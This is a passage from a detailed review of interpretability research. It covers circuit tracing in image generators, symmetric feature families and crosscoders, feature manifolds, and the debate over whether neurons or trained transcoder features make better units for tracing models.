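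A slower version of FLUX.1 showed nearly the same change, with the image stream's share rising from 22.1 to 93.9 per cent. In SD3.5-medium, a model from Stability AI, the share rose only from 8.5 to 63.9 per cent, so the prompt kept more of its influence. SD3.5-medium also had the least faithful graphs of the three. At each step, it runs both with and without the prompt and combines the results, but the graph covers only the run with the prompt.

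#### Replacing a dog and changing a colour

One graph contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to features for cats. The researchers tested whether suppressing it would turn a dog into a cat. Reversing this feature alone produced no cats in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone removed most of the dogs but produced only one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1 per cent of the images. The tests used different intervention strengths, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the negative edges, but the results are consistent with the graph.

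They also studied prompts such as "a white stop sign", where the model tends to draw the object in its usual red. In the graph, features for objects that are typically red excite a red feature in the image stream, and features for the requested colour inhibit it. Suppressing the red feature sometimes gave the right colour, but it worked better to suppress three of its sources as well.

Changing four features might work better than changing one, regardless of which four are chosen. Mazur and colleagues therefore used eight prompts, with 30 images each, to compare ways of choosing the other three. An annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

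| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three that stand out most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Using the graph to choose features produced the requested colour slightly more often than choosing features that are often active together, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects. It still failed on all 30 images meant to show a blue strawberry, perhaps because a strawberry's usual colour is part of what makes it recognisable.

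On SD3.5-medium, among images where the unmodified model had used the usual colour, the graph's features corrected the colour in 65.7 per cent and destroyed the object in 33.3 per cent. The features chosen by joint activity corrected the colour in 41.4 per cent and destroyed the object in 57.6 per cent. The graph's features again did better, but destroying the object in one image in three is a high failure rate. A vision-language model, rather than a person, judged these images.

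In one case, a graph led to a better feature to suppress for removing reflections from images. A feature in layer 12 responds to reflections in water and mirrors, and its graph showed that by far its largest source was a similar feature in layer 11. Suppressing the layer 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 images, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of them. Suppressing the layer 12 feature removed or weakened it in 48 images, but the water or mirror stayed intact in only 18. Suppressing two weaker sources at the same strength changed none of 85 images.

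These interventions are stronger evidence than those in the Gemma study because they used blind judgements and comparison features. But the interventions were extreme. In the colour tests, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by −80, far beyond its normal range. The effects also passed through the last 41 blocks, which the graphs don't cover, before anyone judged the picture.

### Which obstacles remain

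Models without a next-token score can now be traced from another target, such as a caption's vector, an average image vector or a feature inside the model. The choice of target slightly changes what the graph explains. A graph that starts from a cat-eye feature explains that feature, but researchers need to intervene on the feature to find out whether it matters to the picture.

DifFRACT also shows that a graph can keep more than a thousand image positions separate during construction. This requires limiting each graph to 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on an H100. Features left over when the passes run out become error nodes. In a test on 30 targets, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 passes doubled the size of the graph but raised its correlation with the effects of ablation only from 0.66 to 0.69.

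The studies worked around other difficulties without solving them. Freezing attention makes the calculation possible in both directions, but it leaves out how a model determines which patches belong together. This omission could be larger for images than for text, because separate parts of an object in a vision transformer can influence each other only through attention. The Gemma studies left out the encoder, where much of the visual processing takes place.

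None of these studies used a CLT to follow individual features through a vision transformer. CLIP's encoder has only 12 layers, so the CLT trained by Chatzoudis and colleagues needed about 740 million decoder weights, compared with about 13 billion in the Gemma 2 2B example described earlier.

The graphs traced in Gemma 3 4B often contained many nearly identical visual features, so the researchers think a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) might be worth trying. But a CLT merges only copies in different layers. It doesn't merge features in the same layer that respond to one shape at different angles.

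## Features that are rotated or mirrored copies of each other

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder lists its features separately. If a vision model has features for a curve at eight angles, the dictionary contains eight entries and no record that they are related. Researchers group features that are active on the same input into supernodes, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a picture of a single curve activates only one or two of the eight.

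Suppose that eight features for small curves feed eight features for large curves in a later layer, both spaced 45 degrees apart. There are 8 × 8 = 64 connections. If the model treats all angles alike, the strength of each connection depends only on the angle between the two features:

V(i → j) = v(j − i)

Here i and j number the angles from 0 to 7, and their difference wraps around from 7 to 0. The 64 connections therefore contain only eight independent values, v(0) to v(7), where v(0) applies to curves at the same angle and v(4) to opposite ones. A rule such as "a small curve excites the large curve at the same angle" appears eight times in the dictionary's connections, once for each angle.

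Mirror symmetry can reduce the number further. A simple curve is symmetric about its own axis, so a difference of 45 degrees clockwise is the mirror image of 45 degrees anticlockwise. If the model also treats mirror images alike, v(1) = v(7), v(2) = v(6) and v(3) = v(5), which leaves five values.

The number of rotated copies in a family depends on the shape. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so a family of lines spaced 45 degrees apart has only four members. Four lines and eight curves have 32 connections between them, of which four are independent.

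This rule applies to virtual weights but not directly to the edges of an attribution graph, because those also depend on how active each source is. When two features rotate, any displacement between them in the image has to rotate too, as in InceptionV1's grids of weights.

### Why the connections might repeat

Besides InceptionV1's curve circuits, Olah and colleagues describe a repeating pattern of weights between two sets of colour detectors in successive layers. Each detector in the later layer is excited by the earlier detector for the same hue and inhibited by those for slightly different hues, while its weights from detectors for very different hues are near zero. One sentence can therefore describe the whole weight matrix, although they chose these detectors because their connections were simple.

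In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect this. They prove that if a whole network is equivariant to a transformation and its parameters are identifiable, each of its layers must be equivariant too. Roughly, parameters are identifiable if two sets of weights can compute the same function only when they differ in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons. In many networks, transforming the input then swaps activations among neurons, as rotating an image does among curve detectors.

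The theorem doesn't settle the question for the models that researchers want to trace, because it assumes exact symmetry and doesn't cover skip connections, which create the residual stream. Nobody has proved identifiability for deep ReLU networks in general. The theorem also seems more relevant to mirrored pairs than to rotated curves, because classifying photographs rarely requires treating an upside-down dog like an upright one.

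Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a penalty for responding differently to a mirrored image. They looked for a matrix that turns a layer's activations for an image into those for its mirror image. In a classifier that used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in transformers, the matrix's typical error was 19 per cent after the first layer. It fell to 6 per cent when they included the linear part of the second layer.

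The drop has a simple explanation. ReLU and GELU both satisfy

σ(x) − σ(−x) = x

so a pair of neurons with opposite weights can pass a number through the nonlinear step unchanged. The symmetry then appears only when the next layer combines the two neurons. A researcher who looked for mirrored copies among single neurons in the first layer could miss it.

In another of their networks, mirroring the image also made two of the eight attention heads swap roles. A rule for connections that pass through attention might therefore have to swap heads as well as features.

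### Group crosscoders

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) found families automatically by adapting the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several layers. A group crosscoder instead learns one set for several transformed versions of the same image. Gorton used 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and a flipped copy of each, for 32 versions in total. These transformations form a dihedral group, which gives the method its name.

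For each image, Gorton recorded the activations of InceptionV1's mixed3b layer at ten points, favouring those with strong activations and excluding those near the edge, which rotation can move out of the picture. Gorton then followed the same points through all 32 versions of the image.

The encoder receives only the activations a(I) for the original image I:

f = ReLU(W_enc a(I) + b_enc)

The decoder has a separate block of weights for each transformation g and predicts the activations for every version:

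a(gI) ≈ W_dec,g f + b_dec,g

Training minimises the total squared error over the 32 versions plus a sparsity penalty. Each feature therefore has 32 decoder vectors, which describe what the layer would do if the image were turned or flipped.

A curve at a different angle in the original image still activates a different feature. The group crosscoder doesn't merge these copies, but their decoder vectors make it possible to recognise them. If feature j is a rotated copy of feature i, its 32 blocks are nearly the same vectors in a different order. Gorton therefore measured the similarity of two features as

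S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g·dⱼ)

where dᵢ is all of feature i's blocks joined end to end, and g reorders the blocks of feature j.

For example, with only four quarter turns and one number per block, two features might have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose ordinary cosine similarity is 0. Moving the second vector's entries one place to the left makes it identical to the first, so the maximum similarity is 1. A flip swaps the rotated and flipped halves of the vector. It also reverses the order of the turns, because a clockwise turn looks anticlockwise in a mirror.

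Gorton used these similarities to draw a two-dimensional map of the features. The map had distinct clusters, which largely matched the families researchers had found by hand in 2020. One cluster contained divots and corners, arranged from rounded to angular. On a similar map for an ordinary SAE, related features such as curves were near each other, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

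The group crosscoder's map used the maximum similarity over 32 transformations, while the SAE's map used ordinary cosine similarity, so the difference in measures may explain part of the improvement. Gorton also gave no numerical score for how well the clusters matched the earlier families.

The decoder blocks also show a feature's own symmetry. If turning the image by some angle leaves the activations unchanged, the blocks for the two versions should match. The blocks for a curve feature matched again only after a full 360 degrees, while those for a line feature also matched after 180 degrees, or eight steps of 22.5 degrees. The method found these expected symmetries without anyone labelling the features, but Gorton showed this analysis for only three features.

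Gorton had earlier tried to find families in an existing SAE by recording how each feature responded to all the transformed images. Two features belong to the same family if one's responses can be reordered to match the other's. This method doesn't require training a new model and could in principle work for transcoders too, but comparing the features took a lot of computation because each needed a response for every version of every image. Gorton did not publish the results.

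### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to avoid storing the copies. Their method describes an activation as a set of features in a standard orientation plus a transformation that turns them. If x is the activation vector for an image, and M is a matrix that represents a quarter turn, then the vector for the turned image should be

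Mx ≈ f₁Md₁ + f₂Md₂ + …

The matrix M rotates all the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on together by a quarter turn, while the feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on stay the same. Applying M twice (M²) gives two quarter turns, and a second matrix flips the directions.

The training has two independent steps. In the first, the researchers train an SAE to ignore the orientation of the image. One version of this step trains the SAE to reconstruct the original image's activations from those of a rotated copy. Another penalises differences between the SAE's features for the two images, and a third penalises differences between its outputs. In the second step, the researchers train M to predict how the original model's activations change when the image is rotated.

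The second step tests whether one matrix can describe a rotation for all images. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) for quarter turns in five models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the remaining variance that the matrix accounts for.

| Model and images | Assuming no change | With learned matrix | Share of remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, drawn shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
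| MLP, drawn shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The researchers had trained the first two networks, both small, on the shapes themselves. For the three larger, pretrained models, the R² values look high mainly because rotating the image changed the activations little. The matrix explained about one third to two thirds of that change. A single linear rule therefore describes rotation well in simple networks but misses much of its effect in larger ones.

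The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' outputs to test how well those outputs preserved facts about the images. On the drawn shapes, the best equivariant SAE in one setting had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.78 for recognising whether a shape was present, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. For recognising whether a shape was present at a specific position and angle, the equivariant SAE scored 0.58 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.45.

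Part of the larger gain may come from the design of the test. The equivariant method needs the image's rotation angle to turn a reconstruction back to its original orientation, while an ordinary SAE has to recover that angle from the activations. The equivariant SAEs did best on both galaxies and blood cells, where this problem doesn't arise because the labels don't depend on orientation and the classifiers used only the SAE's features.

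But they often reconstructed the activations less accurately, including on all three larger models. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to how useful features are. That may be true for classification, but circuit tracing depends more directly on reconstruction, because whatever a dictionary fails to reproduce ends up in error nodes.

A single matrix also rotates everything in the image by the same angle, so it can't bring both a tilted wheel and the upright tree beside it into a standard orientation. The dictionary would still need separate features for wheels at different angles relative to their surroundings, and a circuit for curves or cars depends on those relative angles.

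### From families to edges

Neither method traces a circuit. Gorton's group crosscoder reconstructs the activations of one layer but does not model the computation that produced them. It can show that eight curve features belong to the same family, but not which earlier features they are computed from. Erdogan and Lucic list circuit tracing across layers as future work. As of November 2026, no paper appears to have traced edges between whole families of rotated or mirrored features.

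The closest work on vision transformers is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which examined SAE features at every layer. In an early layer, it found curve features that each respond to a particular angle and together cover the full circle. It also traced what activates a feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts feed a line feature, lines feed a simpler curve feature, and lines and curves together feed the upper-curve feature, much as in InceptionV1.

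This circuit suggests that the 2020 findings carry over to a different architecture, but it covers only one feature at one angle. Testing for a shared rule would require tracing the other angles and comparing the edges. The method also averages each feature over all the patches in an image, so it couldn't show whether the displacement between features rotates with them.

The direct way to build families into a graph would be to train a transcoder with a separate decoder for each transformation. With 32 transformations, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained on CLIP would have about 24 billion decoder weights instead of 740 million. At ten bytes per weight, training them would take about 240 gigabytes of memory. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would need about 3.6 billion decoder weights. Either way, the original model would also have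 to process every image 32 times.

The matrix from equivariant SAEs suggests a cheaper approach. CLIP's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a matrix for one rotation has only about 590,000 weights. Suppose that turning the image changes the stream from x to Mx, and that a feature writes d, which a later feature reads along e. The turned copy of the first feature writes Md. The turned copy of the second has to respond to Mx exactly as the second responds to x, so it must read along (M⁻¹)ᵀe. The virtual weight between the copies is then

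(Md) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀe) = d · e

so every pair of copies has the same virtual weight. The calculation depends on M being accurate and on the same matrix applying at both layers. Erdogan and Lucic learned their matrices for one layer at a time. In a vision transformer, turning the image also moves its contents to other patches, so the method would have to keep track of positions too.

Researchers also have to know the transformations in advance. That is easy for rotations and flips, but Olah and colleagues describe families that differ in other ways, such as features for dogs with short and long snouts. No simple operation on pixels lengthens a dog's snout, so a group crosscoder can't be trained to look for it. Families of features that differ in scale are also a problem because their members are usually in different layers. InceptionV1, for example, has small circle detectors in early layers and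 large ones in later layers, so a method that examines one layer would find only part of the family.

The symmetry that models learn is also approximate. Some of InceptionV1's families are missing a rotated copy, which Olah and colleagues call a hole. In vision transformers, the grid of patches adds irregularities, because only quarter turns and flips map a square grid onto itself. One early feature in the residual replacement study detects L-shaped corners only when the corner fits neatly within a patch, so shifting or turning an image slightly can switch the feature off.

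A shared rule can hide such exceptions. Suppose the virtual weights between eight pairs of features at the same angle are 0.50, 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.05. Their average is 0.44, which describes none of them well and hides that one connection is almost missing. A useful graph would have to show both the rule and each pair's deviation from it.

Researchers can use colour to measure how far a symmetry persists through a network. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) changed the hue of objects step by step around the colour wheel and recorded how vision models' activations moved. The activations followed a fairly simple loop, with components that cycle once or twice per turn of the wheel making up 84 to 88 per cent of the movement. This structure weakened with depth, and much of it was present before training. Some of the regularity in a feature family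 may therefore come from the images and the architecture rather than from what the model learned.

### Families without separate members

Curves can have any angle, and dividing them into eight or 16 is a convenience. The separate features in such a family may be samples from something continuous. The same question arises in language models, where it has led to the most detailed account of how one such family acts on another.

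Many texts break their lines at a fixed width. To continue one correctly, a language model must track how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They found ten features for the number of characters so far, each active over a range of counts. One responded to counts of about 35 to 55, for example, and another to about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors, which divide up the possible angles in the same way.

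They then averaged the model's residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a smooth, twisting curve, often called a manifold, that lay almost entirely within six dimensions. The ten features approximate the curve by marking points along it, and usually two or three are active together to represent a position between those points. When the researchers replaced the stream's position in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of where the line would break.

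Another set of features represents the width of the previous line. An attention head compares the two quantities, and QK attribution breaks this comparison into many pairs of count and width features. The comparison also has a much shorter geometric description, in which the head's weights rotate one curve until it lines up with the other.

A simplified version with circles shows why this works. Place a count of i at the angle iθ and a line width of k at the angle kθ. If the head turns the counts by an extra εθ, the dot product of the two vectors is

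cos((k − i − ε)θ)

The dot product is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when the line has ε characters left, whatever its total width. A single offset therefore describes the interaction, with no need for a table of feature pairs. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the dot product would multiply the two numbers, and the result would not peak where they are close.

Several heads do this with different offsets. A single head responds similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two cases.

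Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of reading such a mechanism feature by feature a "complexity tax". They needed the feature description to find the curve, and they don't think it is wrong. Their first attempts, without features, failed because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent separately. Once they suspected a curve, they could generate text with any count and line width and plot the results. Few concepts in an attribution graph can be varied so easily, and the researchers describe their result as an existence proof more than a general recipe.

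Repetition across a family of features is weak evidence that a connection matters, because interference can repeat too. On the curve, count vectors that are close together point in similar directions, those further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further still are slightly similar again. This pattern arises because the model fits many counts into a few dimensions, and the researchers interpret it as a form of interference. It repeats regularly along the curve, just as useful connections would. In the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon, the interference weights are also the same for every feature.

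It is also unclear how many features a continuous family should have. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that they could keep reducing their loss by dividing the circle among dozens of ever narrower features. A larger dictionary might use its extra features to divide common curves more finely instead of representing rarer concepts. Gurnee and colleagues saw little sign of this. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts into similar ranges, although some features split according to line width.

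*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how SAEs represent curved shapes, such as those formed by Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. An SAE could represent such a shape with a small group of features that are all active at every point, or with many features that each cover a small part. The SAEs in the study mixed the two, leaving some parts covered by several redundant features. This could be one reason two training runs produce different dictionaries, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. It could also explain why steering a single feature often works poorly, since steering this way pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

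Bhalla and colleagues also propose a way to find these groups without knowing the transformation in advance. They record which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, then fit a statistical model of those relationships. Features that cover neighbouring parts of a curve are often active together, while distant ones rarely are. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the correct groups, the method recovered them and the shapes they formed. The researchers consider it unreliable on real models because many features respond to several things at once, though they know of no better method. The method also finds groups only within one SAE, so a researcher would still have to work out how one group affects the next.

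## Neurons instead of trained features, and the laboratories' priorities in 2026

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds can vary from one training run to the next, but a model's own neurons are fixed once the model is trained. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons too early and that most neurons have a clear meaning. If so, researchers could trace circuits from neuron to neuron, as they did in 2020, without first training a transcoder.

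### Rereading the InceptionV1 neurons

Two examples from InceptionV1 had helped persuade the field that networks store unrelated things together. One was a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！*, a Chinese article that describes the essay in detail, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face or a spreading jet of water, and that round shapes suppress it. The pictures generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers and fur because the procedure tended to add such details, since ImageNet has so many cats and dogs.

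The other example was the car neuron that feeds a group of apparent dog neurons. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team traced and ablated this circuit again and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. They pass this information to later circuits for both cars and dogs. In 2020, Olah and Cammarata had assumed that later neurons would recover the car from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now says no later neurons do this, and knows of no second published circuit with the same pattern.

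Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers mainly to flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. The 2020 group could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and then found 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

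In a more extreme test described by Leiphone, the team reduced the 480 neurons of mixed3b to ten and retrained the network. One of the ten responded to curves and rings, replacing ten curve detectors at different angles, and two others responded to circles. So a network with few neurons may learn one general curve neuron instead of a separate one for each angle. This is weaker evidence against superposition, which should occur mainly among features that are seldom active together. Simple shapes are common in photographs, so an early layer of a vision model isn't the most likely place to find superposition.

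An earlier paper on the same network, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), found that SAEs could split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. It also found curve features at angles missing from the original family. By contrast, according to Leiphone, Cammarata found that SAE features responded to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons did.

### One main job per neuron

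For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have large positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

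These figures depend on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the researchers examine and on what they count as one job. One neuron, for example, responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the 90 per cent figure as precise.

Cammarata explains such mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This would make the mixture less arbitrary, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem for circuit tracing, because a weight from that neuron still applies to all three strings and a researcher has to find out which one matters on a given input.

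Shone and Dunlap address this by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though the inputs have little in common. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. This rate matters more for tracing than whether a neuron has several meanings across all texts, because an attribution graph covers only one input.

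Researchers also found that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. A neuron graph could therefore have nodes that are understandable individually but too numerous for one person to read.

### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

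They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the contexts where a neuron had similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This test is fairly easy because the alternative was random text, which even a vague description could rule out. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Replacing the true activations with these predictions repaired 73 per cent of the damage caused by removing the neuron, relative to the most the test could repair. The agents could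 also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The token-by-token result applies only where a neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence there, in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their activations. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In a reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned whether such sparsity makes a model easy to read. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

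| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At that rate, a ten-token prompt in Gemma 3 27B would have nearly 3 million neuron nodes before pruning. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token, but it reproduces the MLPs much less accurately. These counts also cover what the model needs for its predictions in general, and explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons.

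inneratom-ai also found that the test in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had left one expert untouched, because it is active on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. A better selection across all experts reduced this to 12 per cent.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody had yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, or tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

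In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results depend on and suggested testing with random words, attempts to get around safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could have one clear role in ordinary text and a different one in these cases, which are often the ones safety researchers want to explain.

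### The 2025 comparison with transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons in March 2025. They set neurons below an activation threshold to zero and repeated the test at many thresholds. On every measure, both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders did substantially better than neurons at any threshold. To compare graphs, they chose a threshold at which the neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders.

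That threshold puts neurons at a disadvantage. Neurons reproduce the MLP exactly, so a graph that includes all of them needs no error nodes for the MLPs, but removing the weaker ones introduces error. Such a threshold would be even harsher in a model like Qwen3-32B, because it would also remove strongly negative activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that Ameisen and colleagues didn't report the simplest comparison, which would use the same tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features.

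Arora and colleagues traced neurons without this threshold in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with SAE features on the verb-agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. That paper had found that neuron circuits needed many more nodes than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. The earlier baseline used the values in a layer's output, after the MLP's second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the activations before that matrix were about 100 times smaller.

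#### Assigning credit to neurons

The other change was a method called RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect on the answer as

effect ≈ (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

Here v is the neuron's activation on an input such as "The parents", v′ is its activation on "The parent", and m is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. As in attribution graphs, the gradient is computed with attention patterns and normalisation held constant. The gradient also passes through the MLPs' nonlinear function, SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. RelP treats that number as a constant too.

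Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers, which can cause credit to be counted twice. If inputs of 2 and 3 produce 6, multiplying each input by its gradient gives both a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient, so each gets 3 and the total is the correct 6. The method needs one backward pass, while the approach it replaced needed ten.

Arora and colleagues then set all neurons outside the selected circuit to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons intact preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and averaging only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Neuron circuits did about as well as SAE circuits of the same size, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. The test used the original model, so the results don't depend on how faithful a replacement model is.

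The connections were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80 per cent of the preference. That is too many to read one by one, so a small number of neurons doesn't guarantee a simple explanation.

#### The Dallas circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions. The 23 formed six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name the capital of another state.

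The researchers chose these neurons knowing what the Haiku graph looked like, and they excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand. Some labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

The clearest result involved a single "say a capital" neuron. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 similar questions, and in most cases they could make the model name the state instead of its capital. Many of the CLT experiments needed far stronger interventions. The neuron result is good evidence that one neuron can have a consistent role on related prompts, but it doesn't establish what the neuron does on other prompts.

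This comparison used SAEs, not transcoders, so it doesn't overturn the 2025 result. It also used different models. Arora and colleagues suggest that the newer MLP designs in models such as Llama may make their neurons easier to interpret, so findings about neurons in either older or newer designs may not apply to the other.

Some later evidence also favours neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders imitate an MLP's responses mostly through features that closely resemble single neurons. But *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, still describes neurons as polysemantic and uses transcoder features instead.

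### Training models with fewer connections

A different approach is to change the model so that its neurons are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections. This directly reduces the number of edges, and researchers can read the resulting circuits without a separate dictionary of features.

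But the sparser models were small and less capable, and their circuits don't show how an ordinary model performs the same task. Even in a sparse model, a method that looks for the smallest circuit able to perform a task can select an unfaithful one, as described earlier.

### A comparison that could settle the question

The published comparisons leave out the most useful test, which would trace the same modern language model with neurons, per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each graph would include everything its units can represent, with error nodes only where a transcoder has errors. Researchers would label the units and predict the results of new interventions before running them in the original model. The graphs would also need to be the same size, because a 1,000-node graph should predict more than a 50-node graph.

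Transcoders would be worth training for this purpose if they needed far fewer nodes than neurons to give equally accurate predictions, but there would be little reason to train them if the number of nodes were similar. If neurons gave more accurate predictions but needed many more nodes, the choice would depend on whether AI systems could reliably read and test the larger graphs. The better choice could differ between early and late layers, or between recalling a fact and handling an unusual prompt.

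Such a test would need controls. Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions, which helps test whether a description method would make almost any direction look meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for explicit alternatives like this. The same paper notes that neuroscience research groups reached different results from a single dataset, so it would help to have separate teams label the units and make the predictions. Random directions are easy to beat, however, and doing so wouldn't show that neurons are better than transcoder features.

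For image models, the test should use a vision transformer, because most of the 2026 tracing studies of images used transformers, while the 99 to 100 per cent figure comes from a convolutional network. A researcher using neurons would not need to train transcoders, but would still have to handle hundreds of patches and the attention between them.

### Why the laboratories changed course

While researchers disagreed over the right units, two of the field's main groups gave less priority to explaining whole models. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems it considers important for the safety of artificial general intelligence, where its skills give it an advantage and it can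 measure progress by experiment.

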